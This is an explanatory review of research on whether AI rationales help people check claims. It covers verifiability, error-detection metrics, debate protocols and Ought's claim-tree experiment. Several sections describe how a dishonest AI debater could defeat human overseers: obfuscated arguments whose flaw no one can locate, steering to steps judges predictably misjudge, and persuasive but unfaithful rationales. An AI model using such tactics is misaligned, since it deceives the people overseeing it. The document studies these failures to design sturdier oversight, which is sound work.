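# Do written rationales help people verify AI claims in debate and stepwise oversight?

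## What a rationale is, and what would count as its helping

A rationale is reasoning in ordinary language that accompanies a claim, a step in an argument, or a verdict on someone else's claim. AI systems write many of them, and a person deciding whether an AI is right often has little else to judge by.

An AI can claim that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, without giving any support. It can also add a sentence from an encyclopedia: "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, in the Kingdom of Württemberg". Or it can add a paragraph of reasons: his family moved to Munich in 1880, when he was a year old, and his parents had been living in Ulm before that, so Ulm must be his birthplace.

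The example comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which uses it to illustrate a quotation that settles a question, at least for a reader who trusts the encyclopedia. With the bare answer, the reader can only believe it or look it up. It is harder to say whether the paragraph of reasons helps. It is fluent and its conclusion is correct, but the reader has to take the family's movements on trust, and an equally fluent paragraph could support Munich, where the father and uncle founded their electrical company and the boy grew up. Researchers in AI safety, human–computer interaction and fact-checking have all run experiments on some version of the question of whether such paragraphs help people tell right claims from wrong ones or mainly make people agree.

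Their results only make sense if rationales are kept separate from evidence. Evidence is material that the judge (whoever decides whether the claim holds up, usually a person) can inspect directly, such as a verbatim quotation or a search result. A rationale is someone's account of what that material shows. The two are often mixed together. In the debates about short stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotes. The software highlighted the quotes in yellow, so the judge could tell the story's words from the debater's. Evidence and rationale are even easier to separate in the fact-checking assistant from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which was built at Google DeepMind. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches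 the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim in light of them, and gives a rating. An experimenter can show people the quotations with or without the reasoning and rating.

Evidence can mislead even when every quoted word is accurate, because someone chooses what to quote. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to delegate thinking to experts and machines, came across a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. Genuine quotations from a review, with words like "rich kids" and "slumming brats", seemed to support it, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties.

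### Why human judgement matters, and ways to support it

Companies train AI systems partly on people's opinions of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate those scores, and the first model learns to produce whatever scores well. Michael and colleagues point out that if people can't distinguish true answers from false ones, this procedure trains a model merely to sound truthful. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find that human judgement enters at every stage, from curating the training data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them while they work. One of the bottlenecks they name is "expertise-limited verification", which occurs when a system works beyond what its supervisor knows.

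A client who hires an expert can't easily check the work, because the expert knows more, and the outcome of the advice may take years to show (Ought, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, 2019). The client can ask for reasons, but reasons from a single source may not be enough, because an explained answer can still have a flaw too subtle for the person judging it to spot.

One response is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks a winner; one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali looks better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two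 weeks. The judge hears one line of argument rather than every consideration, and doesn't have to think of the passport problem alone. The debates are for training, and a trained system can give its opening answer without one. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and his coauthors treat as an empirical matter.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who may be defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the wrong answer half the time, doubled the consultant's length limits so that the amount of text per round matched a debate, and let the judge decide when to stop. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF. An ordinary assistant isn't told to defend a falsehood and is probably right more than half the time, so judges' scores in consultancy are weak evidence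 of how well people do with an everyday chatbot.

In factored evaluation, the organiser splits an argument into steps and gives each step to a different judge, who sees none of the others. A debate judge, by contrast, usually sees the whole exchange. Ought's version used claim trees, with a root claim, subclaims under it, and quotations under those. A judge only had to say how likely a claim was, given the material directly beneath it. This approach is attractive because no judge has to keep the whole argument in mind, but it also prevents judges from noticing when two distant parts don't fit together.

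### Persuasive, faithful, checkable

All of these protocols hand the judge rationales, and a rationale can be good in ways that have little to do with one another.

A rationale can be persuasive, meaning that it makes people more likely to believe the claim. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. A rationale can also be faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that actually produced the AI's answer. And it can be checkable, meaning that the judge can use it to find out whether the claim is right with less effort than working out the answer from scratch. Checkability depends on the judge as much as on the text. For example, a reader can check a proof they couldn't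 have found themselves, but only if they can follow each line.

An unfaithful rationale, one that misdescribes how an AI reached its answer, can still help people verify that answer. Suppose an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. It may have reached "not prime" through a statistical hunch about similar numbers and found the factors afterwards. The rationale would then be false as an account of how the AI got its answer, but the argument would still be sound, and a judge with a pencil could confirm it in a minute. Fok and Weld make the same point using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's picture of human thought, in which people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it by slower reasoning. The justification misdescribes how they got there, but it can still let someone else verify the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition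 by Camburu that distinguishes giving a correct argument for the task from describing how the model decided. A faithful explanation can also be of little help in verification. A printout of the weights in a large linear model is completely faithful, but hardly anyone could use it to check an answer.

Faithfulness matters mostly when the judge wants to know something about the system as well as about the claim. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a court sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the court takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the court bases a legal decision on grounds that played no part in the prediction. Faithfulness also matters for predicting what a system will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation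 of one answer helps other models predict its behaviour on different inputs. The explanations helped for every model tested, so self-explanations do carry some information about how a model decides, but even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

The single-decision argument also needs more care when the judge can't check the whole rationale. The factorisation works because the judge can check all of it, but many rationales include statements the judge can't check, such as "I went through all forty trial reports and none mentions liver damage." That sentence is testimony about what the system did. If the system read only six reports, the argument fails, even for a judge who cares only about this one claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists unsupported use of evidence among the failures that a persuasive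 but unfaithful explanation can hide.

This helps with an apparent contradiction in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", but later recommends that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate critically, not as faithful accounts of its reasoning. The warning is sound for anyone who acts on a belief about the system or on its testimony, but too strong for someone who has verified every step of an argument and acts on the conclusion.

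### Fok and Weld's thesis

Fok and Weld were trying to explain confusing results from many experiments that gave people AI recommendations with explanations attached. The explanations mostly failed to produce complementary performance, where the human and the AI together do better than either does alone. Sometimes they made people trust the AI more when it was wrong. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person make a decision only to the extent that they let that person verify the answer.

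Their model case is a maze. An AI says that a route exists from entrance to exit, and the person has to accept or reject this claim. Without an explanation, the person can trust the AI blindly, ignore its advice, or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems with this asymmetry, where a solution is very hard to find but quick to check.

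Verification can be partial. If a drawn route runs through a wall, that route fails, but another may exist, so the explanation can confirm a "yes" but not a "no". A drawing of 90% of the route would probably save enough effort to be useful. If the question is instead which of three exits has the shortest route, a single drawn route barely helps, because the reader knows nothing about the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to all three would be enough. Even then, the reader can compare the three lengths but has to trust that each route is the shortest to its own exit.

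The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether it helps a reader verify an answer. Besides the Einstein quotation, Fok and Weld show an AI that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, including praise for the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible. Both explanations quote the source, but only the Einstein quotation settles the question it was meant to answer. A reader who looks only at the highlights in the review will become more confident in a wrong answer.

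The thesis is a well-motivated hypothesis, but it has little direct support for prose in particular. Fok and Weld's table of earlier studies has 29 rows. In five, by their assessment, the explanation enabled verification, and all five found complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 found none, and in the remaining three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce it without any explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification when the outcomes were already known, and tasks with easily checked answers may differ from predicting recidivism in many other ways. Most of the rows also concern highlighted words or lists of influential factors. Only seven concern rationales, including four of the five in which the explanation enabled verification.

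It also has a gap, which a thought experiment that Jacovi and Goldberg devised for another purpose shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights are unfaithful by design and verify nothing. Users would still do better with them, because they'd trust the answers whose explanations looked sensible. So an explanation can help as a cue, as long as wrong answers come with bad-looking explanations. This help is fragile, because training that rewards a model for convincing people will tend to remove the bad-looking explanations that marked wrong answers.

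### Two accuracies instead of one

To find out whether a rationale helps, an experimenter needs to score the judge separately on the claims the AI gets right and the claims it gets wrong. Let $A=1$ when the AI's claim is right and $A=0$ when it is wrong. Let $H=1$ when the judge's verdict is correct, which means accepting a right claim or rejecting a wrong one. In the notation of Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the two accuracies are

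$$q_1 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=0).$$

For a judge who accepts or rejects, $q_1$ is the share of right claims accepted and $q_0$ is error detection, the share of wrong claims rejected. If the AI is right on a fraction $p$ of claims, overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0.$$

Now suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims. Without a rationale, the judge accepts 80% of the right claims and 40% of the wrong ones. With a rationale, those figures rise to 95% and 60%. Over 1,000 claims:

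| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted (of 900) | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong claims rejected (of 100) | 60 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 780 | 895 |

Overall accuracy rises from $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 78\%$ to $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 89.5\%$, but error detection falls from 60% to 40%. If a study reported only overall accuracy, the result would look like a large success.

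A judge who accepts every claim unread scores 90%, a little better than the careful judge with the rationale. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the same 90% case to show why overall accuracy is a poor measure, and their balanced verifiability score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The rationale raises the careful judge's accuracy by 15 points on right claims and lowers it by 20 on wrong ones, so it improves overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If right and wrong claims were equally common, the rationale would lower the judge's accuracy from 70% to 67.5%.

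The rationale still carries some information. A judge without one could accept the same 60% of wrong claims by flipping a third of all its rejections to acceptances at random, but it would then accept only about 87% of right claims, rather than 95%. With the rationale, the judge accepts 135 more right claims and 20 more wrong ones, which is a net loss if each accepted error does more than 6.75 times the harm of a mistaken rejection. Accepted errors probably aren't that harmful in a trivia app, but they could easily be when a monitor is checking whether an AI agent's plan is safe. A rationale that raised both $q_1$ and $q_0$ would be an improvement however harmful each kind of error was.

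The standard names for the two failures are under-reliance and over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting AI claims that are right, and in the example it falls from 20% of right claims to 5%. Over-reliance often means any acceptance of a wrong claim, but a more useful measure is how much more often the judge accepts wrong claims with the help than without it. In the example, that increase is 20 percentage points.

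Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcome in this way and would rather grade their strategy. They argue that someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, yet the usual definition would call that choice inappropriate whenever the AI was wrong. Grading the strategy seems right for a person who just wants the best available answer. It doesn't carry over well to oversight, where the person is there to catch the AI's errors and a judge who always defers would have an error detection of zero.

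The pattern in the worked example also appears in real data. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted panels of three people with panels that had an AI assistant, on nearly 4,000 safety-related questions. With one of the two assistants, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the AI model got wrong when it answered alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The people in each condition were recruited in separate rounds, without confirmed random assignment, so differences between the participants may explain some of that 14-point drop, but probably not all of it.

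## What the theory of debate asks of the person who judges a step

Irving and colleagues explain what debate is supposed to achieve with the example of a thousand-page proof in a field the judge has never studied. Many people who couldn't check the whole proof could still check a single line of it. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice has to attack some part of that answer, Bob has to defend that part, and they go on until they disagree about one inference. The judge may then see something like this: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, this functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so this functor is unique. Someone with no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Alice can't switch to another line,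 because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

Irving and his coauthors expect readers to find this uncomfortable. They ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

### One path through a large argument

A smaller example shows why checking a single step can be enough to judge a whole claim. (From here on, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.) Suppose Alice says that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and she gives 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 upwards, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and she has to split that as well. At each split she can count one half correctly, but then her count for the other half must include the extra prime. After about seven splits, she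 is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 7 × 13 = 91, so Alice loses without the judge having to count the primes.

The same halving shortens any long chain of reasoning. Alice states what is supposed to be true at the midpoint, Bob chooses which half to fight over, and a million steps come down to one in 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human with $H$, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer only fairly easy questions $q$. If an AI supplies a solution $x$ and $H$ checks it, the pair can handle questions of the form "is there an $x$ that passes?" With an opponent who replies $y$, the form becomes

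$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

meaning that Alice has a statement that survives everything Bob could say. As the rounds grow in number, debate reaches a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never play a bad move.

The theory also gives weight to unsupported prose, because a judge can believe an assertion when an opponent who could expose it, and would win by doing so, lets it pass. Irving and his coauthors built a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The players can say what they like, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole game. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can take it to be green without seeing it. In informal play, the researchers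 found lying extremely difficult as long as the players knew the game.

The judge also has to accept that refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win, because otherwise the debate couldn't narrow to a single line of argument. This differs from ordinary competitive debating, where a speaker loses credit for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows only that the weak one was misleading, the judge is still supposed to rule for Alice. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will need explicit instructions to do this.

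### The human as an oracle

Later papers model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. A researcher writes the instructions in ordinary language: find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine the results. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so each such decision is a query to the oracle. An AI could carry out the plan by predicting what an expert would say each time, but checking every prediction would take an enormous amount of expert time.

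Debate reduces the checking to one query. One debater, Alice, writes out every step, including her predictions of the human's answers, and the other, Bob, picks one step he says is wrong. A verifier looks at that step alone, asks the human if necessary, and declares Alice the winner if the step is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, under such a protocol, whoever argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computation.

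In this theory, the "correct" answer is the one the instructions would produce if people answered every query. The model therefore has no way to represent people who are reliably wrong. If experts would accept a study with a subtle flaw, the "correct" review includes that study, and so does the review produced by a debate that works perfectly. The model does allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days. Alice predicts the probability of a yes, and if Bob disputes her prediction, the verifier asks the question repeatedly and compares the answers with it.

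### What a 10% error rate does to an argument

Real judges make mistakes, and in factored evaluation, where a different judge examines each step, even small error rates compound across steps. Suppose an argument stands only if every step passes, as under the weakest-link rule that Ought used, and each judge wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, independently of the other steps. A sound argument of $n$ steps then survives with probability $0.9^n$, which is 66% for four steps and 12% for twenty.

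A majority vote among three judges helps. The panel rejects a sound step only when at least two judges err, which happens 2.8% of the time, so a sound 20-step argument is accepted with probability $0.972^{20}$, or about 57%. That takes 60 judgements. Five judges per step would raise the probability to 84% and take 100 judgements.

To see what this does to error detection, add an assumption about flawed steps, say that a single judge misses one 30% of the time, and give each bad argument exactly one:

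| | One judge per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps: sound arguments accepted | 66% | 89% |
| 4 steps: flawed arguments rejected | 78% | 80% |
| 20 steps: sound arguments accepted | 12% | 57% |
| 20 steps: flawed arguments rejected | 96% | 87% |

These judges reject 96% of the flawed arguments, but they also reject 88% of the sound ones, so a rejection is almost no evidence that an argument is flawed.

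Voting only helps with errors that differ from one judge to the next. Suppose instead that practically everyone rejects the same 10% of sound steps, perhaps because those steps sound absurd. A panel of a hundred then does no better than one person, and the 20-step argument still survives only 12% of the time. Irving and colleagues list majority voting as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and researchers later tried voting with human judges. It should work when the judges' prior beliefs differ, but if they all hold the same mistaken belief, a vote will confirm it.

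In debate, the human judges only one step, so random errors don't compound across the argument. If people reject 10% of sound steps at random, an honest Alice with a 20-step argument loses 10% of the time instead of 88%. But Bob chooses the step. If he can predict which sound steps people will reject, he needs only one of them, and when each step has a 10% chance of being one he can exploit, 88% of 20-step arguments contain at least one. Training debaters to win will tend to produce debaters that find such steps. Errors that an opponent can predict are therefore much more harmful to an honest debater than the same number of random ones.

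### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half contained the lie, but a debater can't always locate the error. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

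Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, but whose factors nobody can find. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he can't always say which, because if he could, he could factor the number.

Alice can defend any false claim $F$ this way. She picks a statement $A$ that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and nobody knows which. She can then support each of them in the same way. After five rounds there are 32 claims, of which 31 are true, and Bob can honestly say only that each has about a 3% chance of being wrong.

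An honest debater with a long argument is in almost the same position, because a dishonest opponent can also say "one of these is probably wrong, but I can't tell which" about true claims. Barnes and Christiano laid out one honest argument that already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. They found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask. A judge who gets one step in ten wrong can't meet that standard.

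Honest experts often know an answer through long experience and have to construct a separate argument that a layperson can follow. An argument can therefore be unfaithful to how the expert reached the answer without being bogus.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose a problem, either because the argument is small enough or because it would fail only if it had many flaws.

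### Protocols in which nobody has to find the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of picking out the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the procedure on that subclaim, and in the last round the human's answer shows whether she was right. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right, and loses them if she got it wrong. She can also score when his estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with his estimate for the claim they came from. The points at stake increase with each round.

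Suppose Alice splits her claim into eight subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a one-in-eight chance of being false. Alice has to guess which one to attack and will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only an eighth. If she does the same thing one level down, his estimate will be off by about a sixty-fourth, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who, using computing effort comparable to hers, makes estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth. The effort he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so the theorem suits arguments that branch into a few parts at a time.

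The drawback is that Bob can use the same vagueness against honest arguments. If Alice has a sound chain of 20 steps, he can put a 5% doubt on each and claim that exactly one of them is false. Each estimate is only slightly off, so Alice gains little by attacking any of them, yet together they imply that her conclusion is certainly wrong. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong,

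$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the errors are correlated. A low $\rho$ means a sturdy argument. If two-thirds of the published studies on a drug find that it works, then a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of 20 steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 20. (An earlier version of the main theorem had an error that came from defining stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall chance of error.)

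Stability affects how useful the protocol is, but not how safe it is. If Alice is right but can find only a fragile argument, she loses. If she is wrong, Bob can still beat her on average, whether or not her argument is stable. It seems sensible for oversight to err towards rejecting true claims, but requiring stability excludes many arguments, including most mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker instead.

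*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees with simpler rules. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses at once. For example, if a claim rests on 50 favourable papers out of 99, a single bad paper reverses the result. If Bob doesn't show this, he draws a subclaim at random, with weights that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from that subclaim until the human judges the last one. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. If Alice is lying, each draw has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim, so over $d$ levels a single debate catches her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

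For example, if every claim rests on 99 others and the argument goes three levels deep, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With $\rho = 4$, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Doing better would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgement, which they think is implausible.

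The figure of 190 debates assumes a human who never errs on the final claim. With a 10% error rate in both directions, an honest Alice would lose about 19 of the 190, and a lying Alice might lose only about 21. Telling them apart would take several thousand debates, or several judges on each final claim. In training, this mostly adds work, since random errors average out over many debates, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to use the protocol to check one particular answer.

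### Errors that everyone makes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to keep a research AI honest. It divides the case into four claims: training has found a debate strategy close to the best one, that strategy gives mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low once the system is in use, and the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

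Human judgement matters most for the claim about correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, $M$, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each branch. Running $M$ would be wholly impractical, so the aim is for debate to reach the same answers with far less work. In their plan a model imitates the human judges, so systematic errors can arise where people's judgements differ from reality or where the model's differ from people's. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Trial debates in mathematics could show how often judges go wrong, but the results might not apply to questions without a known answer.

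$M$ can also fail when every judge is right. "Safe" might mean "passed the tests" in one subclaim and "will do no harm" in another. Each subclaim could be true, and a judge who sees only one wouldn't notice the switch. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that helps its side. Prover-estimator debate has no such safeguard.

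Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems and point to a 2025 proposal by Irving. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that no one knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds if that many of the human's answers are wrong.

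Deciding what counts as "the total" is difficult. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained to win might steer nearly every debate into that 1%, so a low error rate on ordinary questions does not ensure a low error rate in debates. But if the total is very broad, all the questions that bear on one dispute might fit within Bob's allowance, and he could then overrule the human on every one. It is also hard to estimate $\varepsilon$ where nobody knows the right answers, although a larger team with more time could judge a sample again.

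*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Debate and related methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask. But suppose the task is to decide whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. One subtask might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is. Experts can disagree about that even after hearing every argument, and an oracle that returns yes or no then represents one side of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting up the work is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true in AI safety research.

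They also doubt that current protocols can put the parts back together. For example, ten papers might each find that the agent is harmless, and each might have a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if they are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this concern, because Bob's estimates can include how the subclaims depend on one another. But the human is finally asked about a single claim and never gets to judge the dependence itself.

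### What a rationale can contribute

In these protocols, a judge cannot accept a statement merely because a debater explained it well. Either the opponent lets it stand, the debaters break it down further, or the human answers it directly. For example, if both debaters have the forty trial reports, the earlier claim that none of them mentions liver damage breaks into forty smaller claims, and Bob can dispute the one about report 17 by pointing to page 6. If only Alice has read the reports, her claim is testimony, and the theorems give the judge no reason to believe it. The same is true of "A toxicologist would find this pattern reassuring" unless Alice can say which pattern, and why it is reassuring, in claims that Bob can dispute.

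This excludes much real knowledge. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would let a layperson reach the same confidence by checking each step. A radiologist may be right about a shadow on a scan because they have seen ten thousand other scans. The judge of a debate can accept that reading only if the radiologist's reasons break down into claims the judge can check, or if the judge has another reason to trust radiologists.

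The theory gives the least guidance on prose that accompanies the last step, which a human has to judge. It models human judgment as an oracle that takes a string of text and returns yes or no. A claim with a persuasive paragraph attached is a different string from the bare claim, and people may answer it differently. The paragraph might draw attention to the word the inference depends on, or it might make a false step sound obvious. The theorems treat either answer as correct because people gave it.

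## Ought's experiment in judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019, William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought tested whether a group of people can tell true claims from false ones when each person sees only one step of an argument. They published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. People who had read a film review stood in for the AI, and people who hadn't read it acted as the overseers.

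The design followed an earlier game that had stalled. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who must say what a critic thought of an album but can read only 650 characters of text. Two experts who have read the whole review offer rival answers. One is honest, the other is trying to trick the judge, and neither can fake a quotation. The judge may ask up to six questions, and each question starts a new round in which a different judge must choose between the experts' answers to it. One of these games ran for more than two months and used 42 questions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, but still hadn't produced an answer.

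Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning experts, but many of the techniques they found worked only for music reviews. The researchers also saw that one careless judge could let the dishonest expert win, so they wanted several people to do each piece of work. Saunders had suggested that the experts write out their whole argument in a standard format at the start for the judges to check. The claim trees in the later experiment closely resemble this proposal.

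### Building a claim tree

For each tree, an expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and that opinion served as the correct answer. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims with quotations under each one. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step using only quotations.

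Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and judged how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and judged how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and explained it in writing.

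The researchers built 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which every step had at least four judgments. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 on bare claims, 344 on depth-1 trees and 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. The depth-2 trees averaged about four steps and 32 judgments each.

### Turning 32 judgments into one verdict

To combine the judgments, the researchers ranked the probabilities for each step from lowest to highest and took the value at a chosen percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if that value was above a chosen threshold, and the tree counted as true only if all its steps were valid (the weakest-link rule). A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges, and a high threshold requires more confidence from everyone.

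One of the false claims, slightly simplified, was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The expert gave four subclaims in support. This makes five steps, one for each subclaim and one for the inference from the subclaims to the root claim. The probabilities here are invented to show how the rule works:

| Step | Four judgments (%) | 25th percentile | Median |
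|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history | 70, 80, 85, 95 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism | 60, 75, 80, 90 | 71.25 | 77.5 |
| The reviewer describes its politically charged reception | 75, 80, 90, 95 | 78.75 | 85 |
| The reviewer is excited that it is spreading despite the ban | 40, 60, 80, 90 | 55 | 70 |
| The root claim follows from these four | 60, 70, 85, 90 | 67.5 | 77.5 |

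At the 25th percentile, the subclaim about the reviewer's excitement scores lowest, at 55%. With a threshold of 50%, the tree passes, so the false claim counts as true. If the researchers use the median and a threshold of 75%, the same subclaim scores 70% and the tree fails, even though the judges' ratings are the same.

### What the judges could and couldn't tell

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to pick, they got 20 of the 51 right. Whatever judges achieved at depths 1 and 2 must therefore have come from the arguments, not from general knowledge about film reviews.

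Ought cared most about not accepting false claims. For each depth, the researchers looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. At depth 2, the best choice was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. This gave a precision of 0.91 and an overall accuracy of 0.69. Recall, the share of true claims accepted (the $q_1$ of the earlier example), was 0.42. The judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims.

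The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data. They had fixed a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the new set-up was too different for it to be useful. Other settings give very different pictures of the same 1,552 judgments:

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims rejected (of 25) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
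| 1st, 23% | 10 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 25th, 25% | 23 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
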